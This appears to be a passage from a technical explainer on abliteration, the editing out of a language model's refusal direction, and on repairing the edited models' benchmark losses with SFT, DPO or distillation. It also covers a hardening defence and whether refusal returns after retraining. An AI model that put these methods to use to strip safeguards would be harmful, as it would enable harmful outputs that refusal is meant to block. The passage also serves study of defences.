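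The earlier post reports no capability scores. In a comment on it, the developer of an automated abliteration tool reported slightly worse results from an essentially equivalent change. The developer also doubted Lai's theory that the model represents a push toward refusal separately from a push away from compliance, because the two always occur together in training and there is no obvious reason the model would learn to separate them.

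Young, who notes that both refinements are documented mainly in blog posts, makes a larger comparison in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*. Across ten models, the plain edit lowered scores on five benchmarks by an average of 0.4 points, and an edit with both refinements lowered them by 0.3, a negligible difference. But models given the refined edit refused an average of only 21% of harmful prompts, compared with 52% after the plain edit. The refinements therefore seem to remove more refusal without lowering scores further, though Young always applied them together, so the study can't show which one is responsible. They also don't always prevent serious damage, since the corrected edit that badly damaged Gemma-4-31B also combined a projected direction with restored norms.

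### Models trained to refuse at length

If abliteration does damage by removing information that refusal shares with other functions, it should do more damage to models in which they share more. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, though their aim was to protect refusal. They reasoned that because ordinary refusals are short and formulaic, the refusal signal is concentrated in one direction, which makes it easy to remove. So they fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts with longer answers that gave a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then an ethical reason. They mixed in 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers to keep the models useful. The table compares the original models with these hardened versions.

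| Model | Version | MMLU before edit (%) | MMLU after edit (%) | Refusals after edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 47.5 | 46.8 | 20.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Hardened | 46.4 | 41.8 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 65.6 | 64.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Hardened | 65.0 | 64.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original | 60.9 | 59.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hardened | 59.6 | 54.4 | 96.7 |

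Abliteration lowered the MMLU scores of the hardened Llama-2-7B by 4.6 points and the hardened Qwen2.5-1.5B by 5.2 points, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 for the original versions. On ordinary web text, the perplexity of the hardened Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 26.7 to 49.5, while that of the original rose only from 24.1 to 24.7. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the longer refusals had become more intertwined with the models' general functions. This is plausible because a hardened model begins its answer to a harmful prompt by explaining the topic, so the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts at that point may be closely related to explaining things in general.

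The extra loss in the hardened models might instead come from a poor choice of direction. The researchers chose the direction that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of the answers coherent. In the original models, some directions removed most refusals and did little harm. No direction removed many refusals in the hardened models, so this rule could select a harmful direction that reduced refusal only slightly. The other candidates give some support to the researchers' own explanation, since directions that removed more refusal generally also lowered MMLU and raised perplexity. However, the hardened Qwen2.5-3B does not fit that explanation, because it lost only 0.5 points, less than the original version, and still refused 90.9% of the harmful prompts.

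The extra damage could itself protect a model by making a version without refusals too poor to be useful, but only if the damage lasts. An attacker who can fine-tune the edited model might recover the lost points, and the defence would then do little more than require extra training. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not train their models after abliteration, so their results don't show whether the damage lasts. A test would have to fine-tune the original and hardened models in the same way after abliteration and then measure both capability and refusal, because a hardened model that regained its MMLU score but still refused nine requests in ten would be of little use to the attacker. In these experiments, the surviving refusals provided most of the protection. Damage would matter more against someone who pushed the edit further to remove those refusals.

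### How the cause affects repair

An erased average should be easy to repair because the same constant is missing from the residual stream for every token. The error therefore appears on almost any text, and fine-tuning can correct it by restoring the constant or by adjusting the later layers to work without it. Changed norms should also be easy to repair, since each row is off by a single scale factor and the error appears on ordinary text. In both cases, training on one kind of text should help with many tasks.

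Lost information is harder to restore. The model has to carry it along a different direction or start writing along r again. The training data must include examples of the affected task, because text that does not require the information gives training nothing to correct. Repair would be quicker if the same information survived elsewhere in the model. Writing along r again could also restore the refusal signal, which might be difficult to separate from the lost information in a hardened model.

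Lai, replying to a comment on the norm-preserving edit, called fine-tuning a well-established way to smooth over the damage from ablation, but gave no measurements. Seeing which scores recover could help identify the cause of the damage. If brief training on general text restored scores on every benchmark, a missing constant or a wrong scale would be the likelier cause. If scores recovered only on tasks covered by the training, the edit had more probably removed information those tasks need.

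## How can further training repair an abliterated model?

Developers can repair an abliterated model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, or distillation, which uses the source model's output probabilities. Only distillation directly trains the model to match the source model, and a complete match would also bring back refusal. Labonne chose DPO in 2024 because SFT seemed likely to break the model. Later experiments suggest that DPO does little harm to existing abilities, and that SFT does much less harm when developers tune it to preserve them.

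All three methods adjust the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a target. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. The choice of loss matters because training reliably corrects only damage that raises the loss.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT trains a model to reproduce example answers one token at a time. For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

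L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.303. Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that the model considers least likely.

Suppose abliteration lowered the probability of the right digit in a sum from 0.9 to 0.5. An example containing that sum now has a higher loss, and training on it raises the probability again. Almost any example would help correct an erased average, since that error appears in nearly all text. Gromov and colleagues used the same kind of loss to heal their pruned models.

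The example answers also differ from the model's own answers in ways unrelated to the damage. If the source model would have begun with "Certainly" and the example begins with "Sure", this raises the loss just as a wrong digit does. Training then moves the model toward the style and mistakes of whoever wrote the examples. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites earlier research in which models copied another model's style and confidence but not its accuracy. Refusals among the examples also move the model toward refusing. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found that refusal largely returned after SFT on data with about 0.1% refusals.

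The source of the examples also affects how much a model forgets. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two models trained on answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B lost ability on a much broader range of tasks than Qwen3-14B, which belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B. This fits the idea that unfamiliar answers require larger changes to the model, but with only two models, other differences between them could also explain the result.

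*MetaGDPO* (2025) points out that the SFT loss has no term that refers to the original model, so it does not protect abilities that the examples don't use. During SFT, the model also always continues from the example's text, whereas in use it continues from its own. An edited model that tends to make a mistake early in a calculation therefore gets no practice at recovering from it.

### Direct preference optimization

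Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a loss that uses two answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b:

L = −log σ(β[log(p(a) / p₀(a)) − log(p(b) / p₀(b))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and p₀ is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it. Each log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference between the log-ratios.

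At the start the two models are normally identical, so both log-ratios are 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that training raises the preferred answer's log-ratio to +2, making it about 7.4 times as likely as before, and lowers the rejected answer's to −3, making it about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the loss becomes

−log σ(0.1 × [2 − (−3)]) = −log σ(0.5) ≈ −log 0.622 ≈ 0.474

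Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, even though the preferred answer would be less likely than before. DPO improves the ranking of the two answers but does not guarantee that the preferred answer becomes more likely.

The push on each pair also weakens as the ranking improves. It is proportional to σ(−x), where x is the number in the loss. In the example, σ(−x) falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.378. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

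The reference model matters most for healing. It is usually a copy of the model at the start of training. In ordinary use that model is intact, so staying near it preserves its abilities. In healing, it is the abliterated model, and nothing in the loss refers to the source model. Rafailov and colleagues show what this implies for the ideal solution, which is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted:

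p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

R(y) is the reward, the score that the preferences imply for answer y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the damaged model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. If the preferences imply a reward 0.2 higher for the correct answer than for a wrong one, and β = 0.1, the correct answer's odds rise by a factor of e² and its probability rises to about 65%. If the preferences imply no difference in reward, its probability stays at 20%, even if the source model always answered correctly.

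Any repair therefore has to come from the preference pairs. Training on pairs that contrast good and bad arithmetic can make a model favour correct arithmetic, but it may do little to fix a fault that affects both answers alike. An erased average could be such a fault, because the model in training and its reference both start with it. The fault would raise the SFT loss on each token, but DPO would correct it only if doing so helped to separate the preferred answer from the rejected one.

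Using the abliterated model as the reference helps a developer who wants to keep refusal out, because training then keeps the model close to one that rarely refuses. If the source model were the reference, the loss would push the model to regain refusal along with its lost abilities.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In healing, the natural teacher is the source model. At each position t in a text, let Pₜ be the source model's probabilities for the next token and Qₜ the edited model's. The loss is the KL divergence between them, added up over the text:

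L = Σ D(Pₜ‖Qₜ)

In the earlier example, the edit changed the probabilities of "Sure" and "Here" from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%. The loss at that position is 0.116, and it falls to zero as the student returns to the original probabilities. An SFT example that happened to begin with "Here" would instead raise the probability of "Here" further, and SFT would push the student in the right direction only on average over many examples.

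The loss measures the difference from the source model, so it covers any damage that shows up on the training text. Training on it also doesn't introduce a third party's style or mistakes. In principle, the student can't learn more than the source model can teach, which suits safety evaluators who need a healed model that is no more capable than the original.

The training text can come from the teacher or the student. When the student writes it, researchers call the training on-policy, and the student learns what the teacher would do after the student's own mistakes. Thinking Machines used this method for a repair much like healing. It had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, on company documents and chat. This lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 85% to 79%. The company then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the fine-tuned model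 on general chat prompts. The IFEval score rose to 83%, and the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

That recovers two-thirds of the IFEval loss, but IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so the four-point gain is not quite significant by the stricter test. The comparison with abliteration is also incomplete, because the damage came from fine-tuning and the company wanted all of the teacher's chat behaviour back.

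Training on answers sampled from the teacher, with the ordinary SFT loss, is an approximation that takes less compute, but it may do harm of its own. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers, the model's IFEval score fell at any practical learning rate, even though in theory it had nothing to learn from them. The company suggests that each small batch differed by chance from the model's true probabilities, and that these differences gradually moved the model away from its starting point.

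If distillation made an abliterated model match its source model perfectly on every prompt, it would also restore refusal, because the source model's most probable answer to a harmful request is to refuse. Distillation can repair the model without restoring refusal only if the training uses ordinary prompts and the model does not also learn to match the source on harmful ones. This may be hard to achieve, because the model could learn to match the source's output on harmless prompts by writing along the refusal direction again.

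Experiments on subliminal learning give another reason for caution. In these experiments, a teacher model with some trait, such as a love of cats, produces unrelated text, such as number sequences, and a student model trained on that text sometimes acquires the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this happens most consistently when the teacher and student derive from the same model, as a source model and its abliterated version do. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student mainly learns a steering vector, a direction added to its activations that changes its behaviour. Refusal also depends on a direction, so the student might acquire it this way, but these experiments don't show that it does.

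### Full training and low-rank adapters

Any of these losses can train either the whole model or a small addition to it. Full training can change every weight. A low-rank adapter leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model uses

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the correction has rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

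Plain abliteration subtracts the rank-one matrix r rᵀW from each matrix W it edits, so a rank-one adapter on the same matrices could reverse it exactly. That would also restore refusal, so healing requires a different correction, which might need a higher rank. An edit that also restores the row norms is harder to reverse. Scaling each row by its own factor generally makes the total change to the matrix full-rank, and a low-rank adapter could only approximate the reversal.

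Limiting how much further training changes a model protects its existing abilities, but it also limits what the model learns. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of different ranks on legal material. Higher ranks improved performance on legal tasks but caused more forgetting elsewhere. Thinking Machines found that a model trained with an adapter learned less from the company documents than one trained in full, and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions. Repairing an abliterated model with an adapter may therefore cause fewer side effects but restore less of what was lost.

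The choice between adapters and full training could also affect whether distillation passes on refusal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the technique behind these adapters. If that is correct, full training would be less likely to pass on refusal through subliminal learning, though the model could still relearn it in other ways.

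### Is preference training safer than SFT?

*Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* argues for repairing the model with DPO rather than SFT. Labonne reasoned that Llama 3 8B Instruct, like most fine-tuned models, is "quite brittle" under SFT, so another round would probably damage it, while preference training is "quite light" and should be safer. DPO recovered most of the abliterated model's lost performance, but Labonne did not try SFT for comparison. The DPO run also trained an adapter, which could itself explain why the training did little damage.

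*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on one task lowered its scores on others much less with reinforcement learning than with SFT. The experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative of Labonne's model, on one task at a time and measured the average change on others. SFT on answers from a larger Llama model lowered the other scores by 27.8 to 38.5 points, depending on the task, which at first seemed to confirm that such models are brittle. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. One version, GRPO, lowered the other scores by at most 3.4 points, and a simpler version, REINFORCE, by at most 7.7. Two of the tests behind these averages measured safety behaviour, which an abliterated model has mostly lost already, so the averages don't directly measure how much ability such a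 model would lose.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, revisited the worst of these cases, in which the new task was MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT improved MMLU more than with the earlier settings and caused essentially no loss elsewhere. In another experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B, two SFT runs differed by only 1.03 points on a new task, but the gentler run kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities.

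Tuning did not always prevent forgetting. On questions from the US bar exam, the SFT run with the best balance of gains and losses still lost 9.9 points on earlier abilities. A form of on-policy distillation lost 5.4 points and learned slightly more.

Labonne's warning therefore holds for aggressive SFT but is too strong as a general rule. Healing may also suit gentle training settings better than most fine-tuning does, because it doesn't have to maximise the score on a new task. Joshi and colleagues did not test DPO or adapters, so their study doesn't show whether well-tuned SFT matches DPO.

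There is better evidence that preference training does little harm to a model's existing abilities. Thede and colleagues compared SFT and DPO using the same amount of data, subject matter and learning rate. Across a broad set of abilities and habits, SFT caused an average loss of 12.66% relative to the original models, and DPO 2.71%. Equal learning rates don't guarantee equally strong training, so DPO may have caused less forgetting partly because it changed the models less. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a preference stage that taught a model new facts changed its average on six general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, by only 0.008 points. Half of the training data was general preference data, which helped preserve those scores.

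Thede and colleagues also found that DPO could partly reverse damage from SFT. Llama models' scores for following instructions were 13.5% below the original after SFT, but only 1.7% below after a further stage of DPO. This is closer to healing than the other comparisons, except that the reference model in the DPO stage was the original model from before the SFT, so the loss compared the model being trained with an intact one. The same recovery is less certain when the reference is the abliterated model.

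Training on preference pairs doesn't seem to be enough by itself to limit forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared four methods on science questions. The two on-policy methods caused little forgetting, even the one that learned only from correct answers. The other two, SFT and SimPO, used answers written in advance. SimPO is a preference loss similar to DPO, yet it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. DPO also normally uses answers written in advance, so it may have the same problem. However, DPO has a reference model, which SimPO lacks, and this may limit forgetting.

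Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. A possible remedy is therefore a KL penalty, a term in the loss that grows as the model departs from a reference.

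The evidence that a KL penalty reduces forgetting is mixed. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from reinforcement learning and found about the same balance of learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They credit the low forgetting to on-policy data. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another. However, it had only six results for each combination of model and task.

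Most of this research starts from an intact model, where staying close to the starting point preserves the model's abilities. An abliterated model is already damaged, so a method that barely changes it will cause little forgetting but also little repair. A KL penalty toward the abliterated model preserves the damage along with the surviving abilities. A penalty toward the source model would favour repair on ordinary prompts but refusal on harmful ones.

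## How much did the healed models recover?

In the best-documented case, further training brought an abliterated model's average score back to 55.87, the same as its source model's. Abliteration had lowered that average by only 0.81 points, though. The model recovered from about half to more than all of the loss, depending on the group of tests, but its arithmetic score did not improve. A second healed model scored higher than its source model. Two other abliterated models, which their maker fine-tuned for a stronger character, scored well below their source models on knowledge and arithmetic.

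### Daredevil-8B

Labonne started from Daredevil-8B, a merge of Llama 3 models, made by combining the weights of several fine-tuned versions by a formula, without further training. Labonne chose it because it had the highest MMLU score of any model its size on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face.

Labonne chose a refusal direction by reading the model's answers to four harmful prompts under each candidate edit. Arditi and colleagues had also checked how much a direction changed the output on harmless prompts, but *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* describes no such check. Labonne then trained the edited model with DPO, making one pass over about 40,000 preference pairs. The training took 6 hours and 45 minutes on six GPUs and produced NeuralDaredevil-8B.

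The healed model's Hugging Face card, *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, gives scores for all three versions on the Nous suite, which consists of TruthfulQA and three groups of tests. AGIEval uses questions from exams written for people, GPT4All combines tests of common sense and reading, and Bigbench consists of varied reasoning tasks.

The recovery fraction is the share of a loss that healing regains:

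recovery fraction = (healed − edited) / (source − edited)

It is 0% if training leaves the score where the edit put it, and 100% if the score returns to the source model's. A healed model that beats its source has a fraction above 100%, and one that loses more ground in training has a negative one. On AGIEval the calculation is

(43.73 − 43.29) / (44.13 − 43.29) = 0.44 / 0.84 ≈ 52%

| Benchmark | Source | Edited | Healed | Loss from edit | Recovery fraction |
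|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 44.13 | 43.29 | 43.73 | 0.84 | 52% |
| GPT4All | 73.52 | 73.33 | 73.60 | 0.19 | 142% |
| TruthfulQA | 59.05 | 57.47 | 59.36 | 1.58 | 120% |
| Bigbench | 46.77 | 46.17 | 46.80 | 0.60 | 105% |
| Average | 55.87 | 55.06 | 55.87 | 0.81 | 100% |

The average reached 100% because gains on three benchmarks offset a loss on a fourth. The healed model scored 0.40 points below its source on AGIEval, but 0.31 above it on TruthfulQA, 0.08 above on GPT4All and 0.03 above on Bigbench.

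TruthfulQA accounted for about half of the total loss and nearly three-fifths of the total gain. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* reports that it is also the benchmark that drops most consistently after careful abliteration. But a higher TruthfulQA score does not necessarily mean that lost knowledge has returned. The three groups other than TruthfulQA lost 1.63 points in total and regained 1.34, or 82%.

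Labonne also correctly writes on the card that the healed model performs better than Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat model. This is not evidence of healing, because the edited model was already 3.72 points ahead before any repair. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 51.34 on the Nous suite.

### How reliable is the recovery fraction?

Dividing by a small loss magnifies errors in the scores. The 142% recovery on GPT4All comes from a loss of 0.19 points. If the source model had scored 0.1 points lower, the loss would have been 0.09 points and the recovery 300%. Glass and colleagues, who use a similar ratio to measure how much of an edit's effect survives training, warn that the ratio becomes sensitive when the denominator is small.

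A rough standard error shows the size of the problem. Let f be the recovery fraction, and let σₛ, σₑ and σₕ be the standard errors of the source, edited and healed scores. If those errors are independent,

SE(f) ≈ √(σₕ² + (1 − f)²σₑ² + f²σₛ²) / loss

The measured 120% recovery on TruthfulQA is compatible with no recovery, and even with further damage. The benchmark has 817 questions, so each score has a standard error of at most about 1.7 points. With a recovery fraction of f = 1.2 and a loss of 1.58 points, the standard error of the fraction is up to 170 percentage points. This fraction should still be among the more reliable ones in the Nous suite, because TruthfulQA had the largest loss.

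This calculation overstates the uncertainty, because all three versions answered the same questions. Glass and colleagues account for this in their ratio by repeatedly drawing random samples of the test prompts and using the same sample for every version of the model. Doing the same for NeuralDaredevil-8B would require each version's results on individual questions. It would narrow the interval, but a loss of 0.19 points would still be too small to be informative. Young advises caution with differences of about one point even on large tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, and three of the four losses in the table are smaller than that.

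Chance can also make healing look more successful than it was. Suppose an edit does no real harm but happens to change a few borderline answers from right to wrong, lowering the score by 0.8 points. Almost any later training will change some borderline answers again, and the score will tend to move back toward the source model's. This would look like a recovery of nearly 100%.

Subtracting the healed model's score from its source's measures the remaining gap without calculating a ratio. NeuralDaredevil-8B scored within 0.4 points of Daredevil-8B on all four parts of the Nous suite. This is good evidence that the two models have similar overall ability on these tests, but weaker evidence that DPO repaired any damage, because the abliterated model already scored close to Daredevil-8B before DPO.

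### Did arithmetic recover?

Labonne wrote in the model card that DPO "successfully recovers the performance loss", but claimed in the article only that it recovered "most" of the drop, and named GSM8K as an area that did not improve. The average score on the Nous suite supports the model card's claim, but the suite doesn't include GSM8K.

The Open LLM Leaderboard includes it. The table compares the healed model's leaderboard scores with those of the source model, which come from Hugging Face's *Daredevil 8B*.

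| Benchmark | Source | Healed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 68.86 | 69.28 | +0.42 |
| HellaSwag | 84.50 | 85.05 | +0.55 |
| MMLU | 69.24 | 69.10 | −0.14 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.89 | 60.00 | +0.11 |
| WinoGrande | 78.45 | 78.69 | +0.24 |
| GSM8K | 73.54 | 71.80 | −1.74 |
| Average | 72.41 | 72.32 | −0.09 |

The healed model matches or slightly beats its source on everything except GSM8K, if we count MMLU as a match because the 0.14-point difference is well within sampling error. There was probably little MMLU performance to recover. Hugging Face's *Daredevil 8B abliterated* reports that in late May 2024 the edited model had the second-best MMLU score among models of its size on the leaderboard, and Labonne ranked its source first.

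Labonne's article also reports that the edit lowered every benchmark score and that GSM8K did not improve after healing. If both statements are exact, the edited model scored below 73.54 but no lower than 71.80, and the recovery fraction is zero or negative. The edit would then have lowered the score by at most 1.74 points, or 23 of the test's 1,319 questions. That is about one standard error of the difference between two such scores, so there may have been no real loss of arithmetic ability to recover.

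Labonne suggested that the result "could mean" the preference data needed more mathematics. This fits how DPO works, since training on pairs that rarely differ in arithmetic quality would do little to restore a model's arithmetic. The result would also fit if abliteration had removed information that only certain tasks use.

However, the difference could also be chance, or the edit could have left arithmetic intact and DPO could have lowered it slightly. More mathematics in the data might raise the score in any of these cases, because practice can improve arithmetic even in an undamaged model. A better test would be to heal two copies of the edited model on equal numbers of pairs, varying only the share of mathematics, and train two copies of the source model in the same two ways. If the extra mathematics helped the edited model much more than the source model, it would probably be repairing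 damage.

### NeuralLlama-3-8B

Labonne used the same preference data on an abliterated Llama 3 8B Instruct. The healed model, NeuralLlama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated, appeared on May 26, 2024, according to Featherless' *mlabonne/NeuralLlama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024). A copy of its model card, QuantFactory's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-dpomix-GGUF*, lists scores on the Nous suite. The card does not name the edited model Labonne started from, but the only candidate in its table is the third version of FailSpy's abliterated Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the edited model's scores below are for that version.

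| Benchmark | Source | Edited | Healed | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 41.22 | 40.23 | 41.60 | 138% |
| GPT4All | 69.86 | 69.50 | 69.95 | 125% |
| TruthfulQA | 51.65 | 52.44 | 54.22 | not meaningful |
| Bigbench | 42.64 | 42.69 | 43.26 | not meaningful |
| Average | 51.34 | 51.21 | 52.26 | 808% |

The edited model scored higher than its source on TruthfulQA and Bigbench, which offset most of its losses on other benchmarks and left an average loss of only 0.13 points. Training then raised the average by 1.05 points, a recovery fraction of 808%. That percentage is large because the initial loss was so small, and the result is more sensibly described as the healed model scoring about a point higher on average than both the source and edited models.

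The AGIEval result is the closest here to a normal case of healing, since the edit lowered the score by 0.99 points and the training then raised it by 1.37. Labonne also reports that the training recovered the MMLU score lost in the edit. Yet the same preference data had recovered only about half of Daredevil-8B's slightly smaller loss on AGIEval. Daredevil-8B may have had less room for general improvement because it began with a higher score, but sampling error could also explain the difference.

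Abliteration lowered one model's average across the whole suite by 0.81 points, and DPO on these pairs then raised it by 0.81. The other model lost 0.13 points and gained 1.05. If DPO mainly repaired damage, the more damaged model should have gained more. So at least part of the improvement is probably a general benefit of training on the preference data, which the source models might have gained as well.

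### Fine-tuned Gemma 4 models

Fine-tuning after abliteration can also lower scores substantially. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* compares 23 modified versions of a small Google model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Two of them, Deckard and Deckard Expresso, were abliterated with Heretic, the automatic search tool, and then fine-tuned on their maker's private datasets. The maker wanted to give them a more distinctive character as well as improve their performance, so this was not strictly healing, although the steps came in the same order.

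The comparison does not identify the edited model that either version was trained from, but it includes three models edited with Heretic's original method and not trained further. Their scores give an idea of what the edited models might have scored before fine-tuning. All scores are percentages. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and Big-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Source | Three Heretic edits | Deckard | Deckard Expresso |
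|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 44.02 | 43.39 to 44.22 | 38.31 | 32.80 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 62.91 | 61.95 to 62.42 | 57.56 | 49.33 |
| IFEval | 85.95 | 83.36 to 85.95 | 83.18 | 71.35 |
| GSM8K | 86.96 | 87.87 to 88.25 | 80.21 | 60.42 |
| TruthfulQA (MC2) | 58.68 | 55.29 to 56.58 | 52.85 | 53.00 |
| HellaSwag | 57.94 | 56.86 to 56.97 | 63.52 | 65.14 |
| ARC | 40.10 | 39.76 to 40.19 | 42.58 | 44.28 |

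If the Deckard models started from similar edits, abliteration barely lowered their MMLU-Pro and GSM8K scores, and fine-tuning caused nearly all of the decline. Two other models in the comparison support this. The two are versions of the unabliterated Gemma fine-tuned on reasoning text from Gemini and Claude, and their scores moved in the same direction as Deckard's on all seven benchmarks in the table. Training on Claude's reasoning text lowered the GSM8K score by 17.1 points.

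This case also exposes a worse flaw in the recovery fraction. Suppose Deckard started from an edit that scored 87.87 on GSM8K, slightly above the source model. The fraction is then

(80.21 − 87.87) / (86.96 − 87.87) = −7.66 / −0.91 ≈ 842%

which looks like a spectacular recovery, although the model is almost 7 points worse than its source. The fraction makes sense only when the edit caused a real loss.

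The maker's own tests were much more favorable. According to the card in FriendliAI's *gemma 4 E4B it The DECKARD V3 Expresso HERETIC UNCENSORED Thinking*, the model "retains all its original power". The card lists seven tests, mostly of common sense and reading, and the fine-tuned model beat the original on six. On HellaSwag, the maker measured a rise from 58.6% to 65.1%, and Abliterlitics found nearly the same rise for Deckard Expresso. The two evaluations agree where they overlap, but the maker's set omits MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, on which Deckard Expresso lost 11 and 27 points.

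Much of the loss on GSM8K came from the format of the answers rather than worse arithmetic. The strict scoring in the table accepts an answer only if the model puts a certain marker before the final number. Abliterlitics also scored the models more flexibly, by taking the last number in the answer. On that measure the source model scored 88.0%, Deckard 85.5% and Deckard Expresso 81.0%. Formatting therefore accounts for about three-quarters of Deckard Expresso's strict loss. The remaining 7 points are well beyond sampling error, so its arithmetic probably got worse too.

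A model can also fail by never reaching an answer. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* tested HuiHui AI's abliterated version of a larger Gemma model. The edited model scored 66.9% on GSM8K, compared with 82.0% for the source. It ran out of space while still reasoning on 24% of the problems, compared with 7.6% for the source. On the problems that each model finished, the edited one scored 88.0% and the source 88.7%. Abliterlitics concludes that the loss came entirely from unfinished reasoning. This probably goes too far, because the problems the edited model didn't finish may have been mainly the harder ones, and leaving those out would raise its score.

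The right data for repairing a GSM8K loss depends on what caused it. A model that calculates wrongly would need examples of correct arithmetic, as Labonne suggested. One that has stopped using the expected format needs practice with the format, and one that reasons endlessly needs to learn when to stop. A GSM8K score alone does not show which problem a model has.

### Few published measurements

Labonne's two models from 2024 are nearly the only healed models with published scores from before abliteration, after it and after further training. Each comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. The two models also share a model family, size, training method and dataset, so they don't show what SFT or distillation would recover, or whether a much larger model would respond the same way.

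Later hobbyist work has added little measurable evidence of recovery. In December 2025 a developer uploaded a Gemma 3 model with 4.3 billion parameters to track progress on healing after abliteration with Heretic. Featherless' *DrRiceIO7/HereticFT* (2025) describes the aim as keeping the model coherent but includes no benchmark scores. Abliterlitics' comparison of the larger Gemma also includes no healed models. Of its 12 models, ten are abliterated with no described repair stage, and two are adapters for the unedited model.

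A more informative experiment would try to heal a model that editing had badly damaged, such as Yi-1.5-9B, which lost 18.81 points on GSM8K when edited with Heretic. If healing recovered half of that loss, the recovery fraction would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, even under the pessimistic assumption that the errors are independent. That would be small enough to clearly distinguish half recovery from none or full recovery, which the existing results for Labonne's models cannot do.

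## Does healing bring refusal back or undo the edit?

Further training can bring refusal back while reversing almost none of the edit. Glass and colleagues removed refusal from five models, then trained them on ordinary data. After SFT, the models refused 61% of harmful prompts on average, up from 6%, although the training had reversed less than 1% of the edit. After a form of reinforcement learning, they refused only 7%. The researchers did not measure whether lost abilities returned, so applying these results to healing requires some inference.

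The published results for healed models provide little evidence on whether healing brings refusal back or undoes the edit. The Hugging Face card for NeuralDaredevil-8B calls it "an excellent uncensored model", but this description is not a measured refusal rate.

### Refusal after ordinary training

Glass and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, SOLAR-10.7B and three Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. They gave the Llama models the standard edit, which removes the refusal direction completely. For the other two, they used an automatic search based on Heretic to find an edit that only weakens the direction, by a different amount in each layer.

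The researchers then trained copies of each edited model in two ways, both of which could change every weight. For SFT, they used about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They estimate that 0.1% of the answers, or roughly 260, are refusals. They also used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own answers and a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores them. The reward model gives harmful answers low scores, so RLHF also pushes the model toward refusal, but without giving it example refusals to copy.

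The researchers measured refusal by having another language model label the answers to 100 harmful prompts. Its labels agreed with a simple search for refusal phrases on 92.4% of 3,000 answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each version refused. The last column is a control that shows the unedited source models after the same SFT.

| Model | Source | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then SFT |
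|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
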